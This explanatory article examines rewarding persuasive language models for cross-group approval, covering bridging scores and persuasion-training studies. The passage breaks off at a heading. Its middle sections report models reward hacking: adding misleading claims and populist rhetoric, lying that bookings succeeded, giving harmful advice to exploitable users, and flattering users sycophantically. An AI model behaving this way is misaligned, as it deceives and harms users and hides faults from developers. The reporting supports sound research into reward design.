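# Training persuasive AI on cross-group approval instead of engagement

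## Persuasion, reward signals and the idea of cross-group approval

A persuasive AI is a language model that someone uses or trains to change what people believe, choose or do. It might write campaign messages, sales copy, charity appeals or replies in a political argument. Developers can improve it, like other language models, by rewarding texts that do well on some measure. The obvious measures for persuasion are clicks, votes and sales, but none of these depends on whether a text is true or how it affects relations between its readers. Developers could instead reward cross-group approval, which means approval of the same text by people from groups that usually disagree. Social media companies already use cross-group approval to decide which notes to display under misleading posts, and researchers have proposed it as a training reward for language models.

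### How a reward shapes a language model

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word or word fragment from a list of candidates, each with a probability. It first learns these probabilities by predicting how passages continue in a very large body of text. At this stage the model can imitate a sales letter, but it has not yet learned to favor letters that sell. It learns that through training on a reward.

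Developers give the model a prompt, say a request for a message urging homeowners to insulate their lofts, and let it write several answers. The answers differ because the choice of each word is partly random. People then rate the answers, often by picking the better of two. Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers use a limited number of them to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how people would rate any given answer. Its output is a single number. In a common design, if answers A and B receive the numbers r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

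P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal numbers give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

The language model then writes a new batch of answers, and the reward model scores each one. An algorithm slightly adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. This cycle repeats many times. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the model drifts far from its starting point, because it may otherwise settle on strange text that happens to score well. When developers can measure an outcome directly, such as whether a reader made a purchase, they can train on that measurement instead of using a reward model.

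This procedure rewards a text for its score, regardless of how the text earned it. That does little harm in arithmetic, where a program can compare each answer with the correct one. In persuasion, the measure of success is the reader's reaction, which is also what the text is meant to produce. A sound argument can produce that reaction, but so can an invented statistic or a frightening story about the other party. If invented statistics work better than sound arguments, training will make them more common, even though no developer wanted them.

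### Engagement, reward hacking and polarization

An engagement signal measures reactions such as clicks, likes, shares, purchases or viewing time, whoever they come from. *Bridging-Based Ranking* (Ovadya, 2022), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, gives the example of YouTube, which switched its main business measure from video views to watch time in 2012. The switch encouraged people to make longer videos. Both measures are engagement signals, and both count an enraged viewer the same as a contented one.

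Ovadya was concerned with recommendation systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos each user sees. He argued that they act as a "reward structure for society" because attention brings money, power and status. People attend to threats and sensational claims whether or not they are true. Ranking by engagement gives such content even more attention, so politicians, journalists and anyone else who needs an audience have a reason to produce more of it. Researchers disagree about how much division platforms cause in this way, as Ovadya acknowledged, partly because outsiders have little access to platform data. Still, the argument about incentives extends easily to language models. A politician has other motives and adjusts to a ranking system by trial and error over months or years, while a model in training adjusts to its reward at every step, and any restraint must come from elsewhere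 in its training.

Reward hacking means scoring well on a reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Suppose a charity wants informed supporters. It trains a model to write fundraising letters and uses donations as the reward, hoping the model will learn to explain the charity's work clearly. One letter falsely claims that a donor will double all gifts received before midnight. The letter brings in more donations, so training makes the model more likely to repeat the claim.

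Divisive messages can do a different kind of damage, even when they contain nothing false. Political scientists distinguish ideological polarization, a difference in policy positions, from affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. Researchers usually measure affective polarization with a feeling thermometer. In the simplest version, which *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes, people rate their country's two largest parties from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and the measure is the difference between the two ratings. A voter who gives one party 85 and the other 20 has a gap of 65, but may still hold moderate views on tax and schools.

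### Where the idea came from

Public consultation tools used cross-group approval well before the large social networks did. YourView, a non-profit site that operated in Australia before the 2013 federal election, let people comment and vote on policy proposals. Each participant had a credibility rating, which rose mainly when their comments won support from people who disagreed with them on the issue. Polis, an open-source tool, has been used in Taiwan for consultations on digital policy. Participants submit comments and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. The software groups people who vote similarly and shows how much support each comment has within each group, so organizers can distinguish a comment with support in every group from one that is popular only because its group is large.

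Twitter, now X, took the idea to a far bigger audience. In January 2021 it launched Birdwatch, later renamed Community Notes, in which users write notes that add context to posts they think are misleading and other users rate the notes for helpfulness. The pilot version displayed the notes with the most helpful ratings. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, say this rule caused trouble because contributors tended to rate notes from their own political side as helpful and to label the other side's posts as misleading. Twitter therefore adopted what it called a bridging algorithm. The algorithm uses contributors' past ratings to place them along a spectrum of opinion, and selects a note only if enough contributors with opposing viewpoints have rated it helpful. A bridging score is any number that rises with cross-group approval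 and that a platform uses to rank or select content.

Ovadya's report of May 2022 turned these scattered cases into a general proposal for bridging-based ranking, which he defined as ranking that rewards behaviour that bridges divides. His example is a pair of articles about immigration, one likely to deepen hostility between opposing camps and the other likely to help them understand each other. A system that ranks by engagement will often favour the divisive article because it keeps people ranting and scrolling, whereas bridging-based ranking would favour the other. Ovadya thought that the popular remedies of the time did not address this problem. Chronological feeds reward whoever posts most often, and letting users pick their own ranking system gives them control over what they read but does little to change what writers are rewarded for. Bridging-based ranking could also work from patterns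 of reaction alone, without analysing content, which matters in countries whose languages the platforms' software handles badly.

He did not think the choice was neutral. He wrote that a heavy-handed version might stifle the democratic process or hamper necessary activism. He wanted representative assemblies of the people affected to decide what ranking systems should reward.

The 2023 paper with Luke Thorburn, a researcher at King's College London, supplied the vocabulary that much later work uses. Ovadya and Thorburn define the goal of bridging as an increase in mutual understanding and trust across divides, and they stress that this does not mean moving everyone to the centre or putting an end to conflict. Since no platform can observe mutual understanding directly, it needs a proxy. The paper discusses three patterns of interaction that might serve:

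- Diverse approval, their term for cross-group approval, occurs when people who would normally disagree with an author approve of something the author has made.
- Response bimodality concerns the spread of reactions to an item. A pile of very good and very bad ratings with little in between is a sign of division.
- Exposure diversity occurs when people see content from sources outside their usual range.

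Ovadya and Thorburn considered the evidence for all three limited. They were most doubtful about exposure diversity, because some research suggests that showing people posts from the other side can make relations worse. They found diverse approval particularly promising. They distinguished it from majority approval, which one large group can produce by itself, and from agreement on the facts, since a reader can respond warmly to a text while disputing what it says. As originally conceived, the signal can therefore favor constructive arguments that readers dispute, but it does not test whether a text is true.

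Their paper already counted large language models among the systems that direct people's attention. A later proposal, reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF), would have developers compute a bridging score from the ratings of a diverse community and train a language model to write text that scores well on it.

Four companies have so far built cross-group approval into public note systems. On X, a note appears under a post if enough contributors with different points of view rate it helpful, and the company publishes the code and data. Meta has a similar system for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, a page updated in September 2026, the feature has fully launched only in the United States, where it replaced a professional fact-checking programme. That month Meta also began tests in 16 Latin American countries, as a step toward replacing fact-checking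 there too. Meta's oversight board, which the company funds to review its moderation decisions, objected that notes are not an adequate substitute and often rely on fact-checkers' work, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). TikTok (2025) announced a bridging-based system called Footnotes for its American users, nearly 80,000 of whom had qualified as contributors. YouTube announced a test of viewers' notes in 2024, and its *Testing new ways to offer viewers more context and information on videos* also describes a bridging-based algorithm for choosing which notes to publish.

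All these systems apply the bridging score to notes and don't use it to rank the posts the notes are attached to. On Meta's platforms, a note has no effect on how widely a post can spread. Using bridging to rank a whole feed, as Ovadya imagined, is a larger intervention, and so is training a model on the score.

### Two claims about what pays

The case for training persuasive AI on cross-group approval rests on the claims that it removes the incentive for divisive content and that it removes the incentive for deception. Advocates of bridging often have both claims in mind at once, but the reasoning behind them differs.

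A simple example shows how rewarding cross-group approval can discourage divisive content. Suppose there are 1,000 readers, 500 from each of two rival parties. A post attacking one party wins approval from 400 of the rival party's supporters and 10 of the attacked party's own. A post about rents, which worry both sides, wins approval from 150 readers on each side. The attack gets more likes, 410 to 300. But a simple bridging score, which uses the approval rate in whichever group approves less, gives the post about rents 30% and the attack 2%. Extra approval from the group that already approves more doesn't raise this score, so a writer who wants a high score has little reason to seek it. It is still uncertain whether readers who see more of the high-scoring content will feel warmer toward their opponents.

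The claim about deception also assumes that some readers have both a motive to check a statement and the means to do so. A false statement that helps one party usually hurts another, whose supporters then have a motive to look for the error and to withhold approval if they find it. Something like this reasoning lies behind the expectation, reported by Ovadya and Thorburn, that approval from people unlikely to give it goes together with accuracy and good faith. But political disagreement does not always give readers the motive or the means. Conservatives and progressives alike would believe in the charity's imaginary donor, and neither group would have a partisan reason to doubt it.

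A text's honesty therefore doesn't determine whether it wins approval across groups. An accurate report that a minister took bribes may get no approval from the minister's party, and a bridging score will then rate it poorly. A flattering myth about the nation's history may please everyone. Ovadya and Thorburn give the example of a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority that some people on the left and the right share. They concluded that bridging alone may be too neutral a goal where the quality of information matters far more than mutual understanding. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* similarly says that promoting posts liked by people of differing opinions could conceivably ease polarization, but that a system that waits for those people to agree can still leave misinformation on divisive topics unanswered.

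The claims also require different evidence. To test the claim about division, researchers have to measure how people feel about their opponents before and after seeing the selected content. To test the claim about deception, they need a check on the content that doesn't depend on the raters, such as the verdicts of professional fact-checkers.

Even favourable results of both kinds would not settle what happens in training, because a signal that favours accurate writing on average can still reward some misleading writing. Among notes by human volunteers, those with cross-group approval might be more accurate than the rest even though a minority of them are misleading. A model under training pressure can learn to write more like that minority. Ovadya and Thorburn described a version of the problem on platforms, where promoting puppy videos would produce many more cases of diverse approval without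 changing political discussion. One of their open questions was what "bridging-bait" would look like, by analogy with the clickbait that engagement signals reward.

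## What models learn when they are trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over a simulated audience with sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts, and compared the models' writing before and after. Training usually made the messages more popular with that audience, and in most cases it also made them more misleading or inflammatory. The increase in misleading or inflammatory content varied greatly between models and tasks, and was sometimes too small to rely on.

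### A contest before a simulated audience

In each task, the model turned a real document into a short persuasive message. It wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics products, election speeches from biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts from CNN or Daily Mail news articles. The instructions also asked it to keep pitches true to the product description, speeches true to the biography and posts true to the facts. El and Zou used 1,024 documents per task for training and another 1,024 for testing.

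A small OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, simulated an audience of 20 characters. Their biographies came from a collection of fictional personas that includes Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Each character read two messages about the same document, commented on them and chose one, even if they disliked both. The characters did not see the original document, so they could not check the messages against it.

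El and Zou tried two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they kept the message that most of the characters chose, discarded the other, and trained the model to reproduce the winner along with the reasoning it had written beforehand. This needs no reward model, because the audience's vote decides directly which text the model imitates. Text feedback adds a second task, which is to predict the characters' comments. Training then tries to make the following quantity small:

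L = −log P(winning message | document) − Σ log P(comment i | document, both messages)

The sum runs over the 20 characters, and each term shrinks as the model gives that term's text a higher probability. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the first term.

The models were Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta. Both are small, and anyone can download them. A training run took one or two hours on a single graphics processor, so even a small business or campaign could afford it.

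### Small gains and uneven harms

El and Zou measured success by how often the audience preferred a trained model's message to one from its untrained version. They reported gains in percentage points above 50%, the win rate expected if the two models were equally good, so a gain of 7.51 means that the trained model won 57.51% of its comparisons. They also compared the two trained versions of each model with each other.

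| Model | Contest | Sales | Elections | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning against untrained | +0.08 | +2.41 | +5.44 |
| Qwen | Text feedback against untrained | +0.52 | +3.04 | +7.51 |
| Qwen | Text feedback against rejection fine-tuning | −0.10 | +0.68 | +3.60 |
| Llama | Rejection fine-tuning against untrained | +6.26 | +4.16 | +2.82 |
| Llama | Text feedback against untrained | +5.93 | +4.87 | +2.43 |
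| Llama | Text feedback against rejection fine-tuning | +0.48 | +1.64 | −0.51 |

To look for harm, El and Zou gave GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, each message with its source document and a yes-or-no question. They call these questions probes, and the labels are broader than the questions behind them:

- Misrepresentation, in sales, means conduct that would probably count as an unfair or deceptive commercial practice. The wording follows US consumer protection law.
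- Populism, in elections, means charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken".
- Disinformation, in elections and on social media, means any number or quantitative claim that the prompt does not explicitly contain.
- Unsafe encouragement, on social media, means promoting or glamorizing harmful, dangerous or illegal acts.

The disinformation probe will flag a correct figure that the model learned elsewhere, and it will miss a falsehood that contains no number. In a check of 20 messages per probe, human judgments matched GPT-4o's on 18 for four of the probes and on 16 for the unsafe encouragement probe.

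The next table gives the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged, with the relative change from the untrained model in brackets.

| Probe | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
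| Elections: populism | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |

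Eighteen of the 20 changes are increases. Some of the new messages are worse than the old ones. After text feedback, a pitch for a watch case described it as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. A post about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, put the death toll at 80, although the article had reported at least 78. One candidate's statement changed from a defense of the Constitution to an attack on "the radical progressive left".

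Some of the large percentage increases come from small counts, though. Qwen's social media disinformation rose 188.6%, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Misrepresentation in its sales pitches rose 57.1%, which is roughly five more pitches.

Two of the results also fit poorly with the bargain in the paper's title, in which a model gives up honesty for success. Qwen's misrepresentation rose even though it gained almost nothing in sales, while Llama won more contests on social media as its disinformation fell. El and Zou report a strong positive correlation between gains and harms in eight of ten cases, but each correlation is based on at most three points, from the untrained model and its two trained versions.

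### Mixed pairs and noisy baselines

The abstract gives a tidier picture by combining figures from different models. For sales, El and Zou pair a 6.3% increase with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The 6.3% is Llama's gain after rejection fine-tuning, and it measures wins over the untrained model, not products sold. The 14.0% comes from Llama after text feedback. Rejection fine-tuning raised Llama's misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

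For elections, the 4.9-point gain came from Llama after text feedback. The 22.3% increase in disinformation and 12.5% increase in populist rhetoric came from Qwen after rejection fine-tuning, which gained 2.4 points. Llama's disinformation rose by 26.2% and its populist rhetoric by 8.5%. Only the social media figures all come from one model, Qwen after text feedback. El and Zou's published abstract for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, still pairs the same figures in the same way.

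The 14.0% rise is also fragile. El and Zou averaged three runs of every probe, and the whole increase comes from the first run. GPT-4o flagged 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% of untrained Llama's sales pitches, and 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54% after training with text feedback.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with a different audience, whose members had only five randomly chosen traits: age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in an urban or rural area. On average, the trained models won at least as convincingly as before in sales and elections, but the harms were less consistent. In all four trained models, populist language rose by 14.3% to 24.5% and misrepresentation rose by 6.0% to 46.7%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Disinformation on social media fell in three of the four models but rose by 77.4% in the other, Qwen trained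 with text feedback.

That last figure depends heavily on the baseline. With either audience, GPT-4o flagged 4.79% of the posts that Qwen wrote after text feedback. The untrained model's rate was 1.66% in one experiment and 2.70% in the other, so the increase was 188.6% in the first and 77.4% in the second. An untrained model has not adapted to any audience, so the difference between its two rates probably reflects chance variation between batches of posts. A rise of three percentage points may still be real, but changes of a few tenths of a point deserve little weight.

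Fine-tuning can also make a model less truthful when it isn't being trained to win an audience. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports that truthfulness on a standard test fell by similar amounts in language models fine-tuned on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and in models fine-tuned on an equal quantity of Reddit posts. El and Zou compared their trained models with the untrained versions and with each other, but not with a version trained on randomly chosen messages. That comparison would have shown how much of the change was due to the audience's choices and how much to fine-tuning in general.

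*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (August 2026) reports that training models to favor a company did not significantly increase deception, although *Moloch's Bargain* would suggest that it does. Fine-tuning on answers selected for honesty significantly reduced deception. The training experiments covered only a few models and modest samples, so they could have missed a small increase. Fine-tuning on answers graded for deception made the models' lies succeed more often in some dialogues, without a clear change in how often the models lied. An audit that only counts lies would miss this effect.

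### Persuasion training with human participants

In their revised paper, El and Zou also tested whether the sales gains carry over to people. They showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products, one by untrained Llama and one by Llama after text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. Each person made about 24 choices, but the statistical test treats all the choices as independent, so it probably overstates the certainty of the result. The experiment does not show whether buyers would have noticed a false claim. El and Zou suggest that real users might punish fabrication because they can draw on outside knowledge.

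A much larger experiment, published in *Science* in December 2025, measured both persuasion and accuracy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discuss political issues with language models instructed to win them over to a given position. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

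One part of it tested a reward for persuasion. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. They then used this reward model to choose replies for other models, which wrote at least 12 candidates at every turn. The participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. The persuading models' parameters stayed the same, so this was selection rather than training in the strict sense, but it favors the same kinds of text that training on the reward would.

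Using a reward model to select replies raised the persuasive effect of open-weight Llama models by 2.32 percentage points and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Llama-3.1-8B's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The effect of proprietary models rose by only 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were similar, which gave the reward model less to choose from.

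The researchers used a model with web search to grade the accuracy of 466,769 claims. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It judged 81% of all claims accurate, but the share fell under some instructions. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to argue with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. This version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Outsiders do not know how OpenAI changed the model's training between the two versions, so they cannot tell from this comparison which change was responsible.

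Models may persuade by making many claims, with accuracy suffering as a side effect. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional checkable claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. They also found some evidence that falsehoods themselves don't make models more persuasive. The number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers took the total number of claims into account. When they told one large Llama model to use fabricated information, its inaccurate claims became more common, but it did not become more persuasive.

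If that is right, a penalty for false claims might reduce the model's persuasiveness only slightly, because the falsehoods added little to it. The persuasion reward did not discourage them, since it measured only the change in one listener's opinion.

The training method also seems to matter. The researchers also fine-tuned the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first study. This raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points and did not significantly affect persuasion. El and Zou's rejection fine-tuning also imitates successful texts, but those texts come from contests between the model's own messages, whereas these conversations came from a study that included stronger models. Imitating a successful persuader can evidently make a model more accurate if the persuader was accurate.

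### Rewarding the approval of a single user

Chatbot companies can collect feedback more cheaply than with surveys by letting users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down beside an answer. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when developers use those clicks as a reward in training. The experiments used simulated users and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round the model talked with users and was then trained on their ratings, and harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds.

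The chatbot's behavior depended on what earned a thumbs-up. In one setting, users asked it to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error they could not see. They gave poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In political conversations, it inferred the user's opinion from the question and learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage violence, theft or drug use when users wanted support for them.

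Williams and colleagues recognized that most people would not reward such advice, so they ran versions of the therapy setting in which only some users were "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. The model could identify these users from background information about their character. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to give them harmful advice while treating everyone else properly. Average ratings conceal this form of reward hacking because the other 98% of users receive proper answers.

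Safeguards helped only partly. Mixing in safety training had little effect on the harmful behavior, even when it made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on some public safety tests. Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying that bookings had succeeded, but it learned instead to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. When the chatbot wrote out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being.

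All of this happened with simulated users whose weaknesses the researchers had specified. Five months later, OpenAI had a related problem with real users when it released an update on 24 and 25 April 2025 that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

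The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The chatbot's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the effect worse. Because several things changed at once, the episode is weaker evidence about user ratings than a controlled experiment would be, but it shows that such a reward can contribute to sycophancy in a product with a very large audience.

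It also shows how user approval can mislead a company twice, first in training and again in testing, because a test based on approval is unlikely to catch a fault that users approve of. Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings and patterns of use. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update because of the users' reaction. Its first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

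### Two faults in the reward

These cases stem from two different faults in the reward. The reward may not depend on truth, so an invented detail counts as much as a real one if readers react to both the same way. It also may not depend on who approves, so a message can succeed by delighting one group, or one susceptible person, regardless of what anyone else would think.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) offer a general account that covers both in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. People care about many qualities in a text, including truthfulness, tone and safety, but a reward compresses them into one number, so different texts can receive the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated argument may score equally well, and training will then push a model toward whichever is easier to produce. A reward model trained on human preferences also merges the values of many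 different people into that score.

A little notation makes it clear which fault cross-group approval can repair. Let a_i(m) be 1 if reader i approves of message m and 0 otherwise. With n readers, a simple audience reward is the average:

R(m) = (a_1(m) + a_2(m) + … + a_n(m)) / n

The bridging score in the earlier example of the party attack and the post about rents is the lower of the two groups' averages:

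B(m) = min(R_1(m), R_2(m))

In that example R favors the attack and B favors the post about rents.

Suppose the model changes a true detail into a false one and no reader reacts differently. Every a_i stays the same, and so do R and B. Any other reward that depends only on the readers' approvals would also stay the same, however it combines them. Cross-group approval therefore addresses the second fault directly, but it helps with the first only if the falsehood lowers the message's approval in a group whose approval the score requires.

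The silicone watch case and the charity's imaginary donor fail that condition. So do the death toll of 80 instead of 78 and the booking error that users could not see. To catch such mistakes, a rater needs the source document or the record of what the booking tool did.

The attack on the "radical progressive left" is different, because progressives would presumably not approve of it. El and Zou's training needed only the preference of most of the 20 characters, so a minority's objections did not count. But the populism probe also covers phrases such as "the system is broken", and El and Zou suggest that populist language may appeal across demographic groups. A bridging score could therefore be low for the partisan attack but still high for a slogan against an establishment that both sides dislike.

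Cross-group approval can't be measured in a private chat where the user being flattered is the only person rating the answer. Developers would have to show the same answer to other people. Advice that encourages a dependent user to steal would probably get little approval from them, whatever their politics, so in this case it matters more that the raters are outside the conversation than that they disagree with the user politically. They would also need to know enough about the conversation to judge the answer, which may mean sharing things the user told the chatbot in confidence.

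## How approval across groups becomes a score

The examples so far used the lower of two groups' approval rates as the bridging score, which is one of several possible rules. A designer has to decide how to identify raters who usually disagree with each other and how to combine approval from the different sides. Polis, Remesh and Community Notes make these choices differently, and the same text can rank high under one rule and low under another.

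A small example makes the differences visible. Suppose that 70% of the raters belong to group A and 30% to group B. Statement X has the approval of 95% of A but only 10% of B. Statement Y has the approval of 65% of each group. Their overall approval rates are

X: 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.695

Y: 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.65

A platform that simply counts approvals would put X first, although nine out of ten people in B do not approve of it.

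### Preset groups and the lowest rate

Remesh, an online platform for group dialogue, has the simplest bridging rule. According to Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, its groups are typically fixed in advance, for example Israelis and Palestinians in a peacebuilding project. A statement's score is again its lowest approval rate, now taken over any number of groups:

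score = min(a_1, a_2, …, a_k)

Here a_1 through a_k are the approval rates in groups 1 through k. X scores 0.10 and Y scores 0.65, so Y now ranks first. B makes up only 30% of the raters, but low approval in B can keep a statement's score low even when everyone in A supports it.

The score depends heavily on how the organizers draw the groups, and it cannot reflect a division they overlook. Splitting a group in two cannot raise a statement's lowest approval rate and will often reduce it, because the original group's rate was a weighted average of the two new groups' rates. Small groups also make the score unstable. If only 20 members of B have voted, one changed vote moves B's rate by five percentage points.

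### Polis: groups from votes, then a product

Polis derives the groups from participants' votes, so it needs no information about who they are. The software arranges the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Most cells are empty because few people vote on everything, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It then applies principal component analysis, a standard method for summarizing many columns of numbers in a few. This finds the direction along which participants' votes differ most, then a second direction that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. The two directions become the axes of a map, on which participants who voted similarly appear close together.

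A clustering method called k-means then divides the map into groups. It sets a starting center for each group and assigns every participant to the nearest one. It then moves each center to the average position of its members and reassigns the participants, repeating both steps until the groups stop changing. Polis tries two to five groups and favors the number that separates participants most clearly.

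The bridging score is the product of the groups' approval rates, which Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, call group-aware consensus. For two groups it is a_1 × a_2, so X scores 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 and Y scores 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.4225. Polis actually uses a slightly adjusted rate for each group:

adjusted rate = (number who agree + 1) / (number of votes + 2)

The adjustment hardly matters with hundreds of votes, but with very few it keeps a statement from getting a perfect score by luck. If one person in each of two groups has voted on a statement and both agreed, each adjusted rate is 2/3 and the score is 0.44 instead of 1. This protection is weak, because 0.44 is still slightly more than Y would get after hundreds of votes.

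Unlike the minimum, the product rises whenever approval rises in any group, as long as no group's rate is zero. It also shrinks as the number of groups grows. A statement with 65% approval in every group scores 0.42 with two groups and 0.12 with five, so scores are hard to compare between conversations with different numbers of groups.

The product of the two groups' approval rates can also favor uneven support. Blair and colleagues consider 100 voters, 70 in one group and 30 in the other, and a statement that 60 of them approve. If the approvers are spread proportionally, 42 come from the large group and 18 from the small one, so both approval rates are 0.6 and the product is 0.36. If instead 30 come from each group, the statement has the support of everyone in the small group but fewer than half (3/7) of the large one, and the product rises to about 0.43.

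This happens because the product measures the share of cross-group pairs in which both people approve. The two groups can form 70 × 30 = 2,100 such pairs. Both people approve in 42 × 18 = 756 pairs (36%) in the proportional case and in 30 × 30 = 900 pairs (43%) in the other. Blair and colleagues call this view of bridging "connectivity" and the view behind Remesh's minimum "proportionality". The product suits someone who wants a statement to link as many opponents as possible, while the minimum suits someone who thinks each group should support the statement to the same degree.

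### How much depends on the grouping

Polis's scores depend on how it groups participants, and those groups are sensitive to small changes in method. Blair and colleagues recalculated the scores of 371 comments from one Polis conversation. When they used Polis's own groups, their results matched the official scores almost exactly. When they formed the groups themselves, imitating Polis's method as closely as they could, the comments' ranking remained similar overall, but at least one comment's score changed by 0.565 on a scale from 0 to 1.

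The main difference was that Polis updates its groups as votes come in, starting each time from the previous result, whereas Blair and colleagues clustered the finished data once. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examined 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each and found that, for a similar reason, the exported groups cannot be reproduced from the votes. Gelauff points out that press reports and research papers routinely present the number of groups as a finding about the public, although the software can only report two to five. He advises organizers to run their own analysis after a conversation closes.

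Clustering can also represent individuals badly. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) notes that k-means may put some people in a group whose center is far from their own views. The group's approval rate is then weak evidence of what they approve of.

Even a stable grouping divides people in only one way. Suppose A and B are the supporters of two parties, and 65% of each party's supporters live in cities. All of these city dwellers approve of Y, and none of the supporters in the countryside do. The minimum and the product still give Y the same high scores as before, because they depend only on the approval rate within each party.

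### Using every statement as a dividing line

Blair and colleagues avoid choosing a single partition. They treat each statement in the conversation as a possible dividing line between the people who approve of it and the people who don't. To score statement x, they take another statement y, find x's approval rate among y's approvers (a_1) and among its disapprovers (a_2), and combine the two rates. They repeat this for every dividing statement and average the results:

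B(x) = [b(x; y_1) + b(x; y_2) + … + b(x; y_m)] / m

The letter b stands for whatever rule combines the two rates, for example the minimum.

In the example, let statement P divide the parties, so that all of A approve of it and all of B disapprove. Let statement Q, about rural bus routes, win the approval of everyone in the countryside and nobody in the cities. Assume that X is equally popular in both places. With the minimum as the combining rule, the scores are:

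| Dividing statement | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| P (party A against party B) | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Q (countryside against cities) | 0.695 | 0 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.33 |

X now ranks above Y, because Y fails completely across a division that grouping people by party had hidden. But the result depends on which statements people submit. If the conversation contained three statements like P for each one like Q, X would average 0.25 and Y 0.49, and Y would rank higher again.

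Blair and colleagues impose three conditions, or axioms, on a bridging score and prove that only scores that average in this way meet all three. First, swapping the voters' names must not change the score. Second, replacing every voter with the same number of identical copies must not change it either. Third, if two sets of statements put to the same voters are merged, the score on the merged set must be the average of the two sets' scores, weighted by the number of statements in each.

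The merging condition is the most open to dispute, since it gives a trivial statement the same weight as an important one. Blair and colleagues expect that contentious issues will attract more comments and that moderators will remove irrelevant ones. They also suggest that people or language models could rate how substantial each comment is, so that platitudes would count for less.

### Two ways to combine the rates

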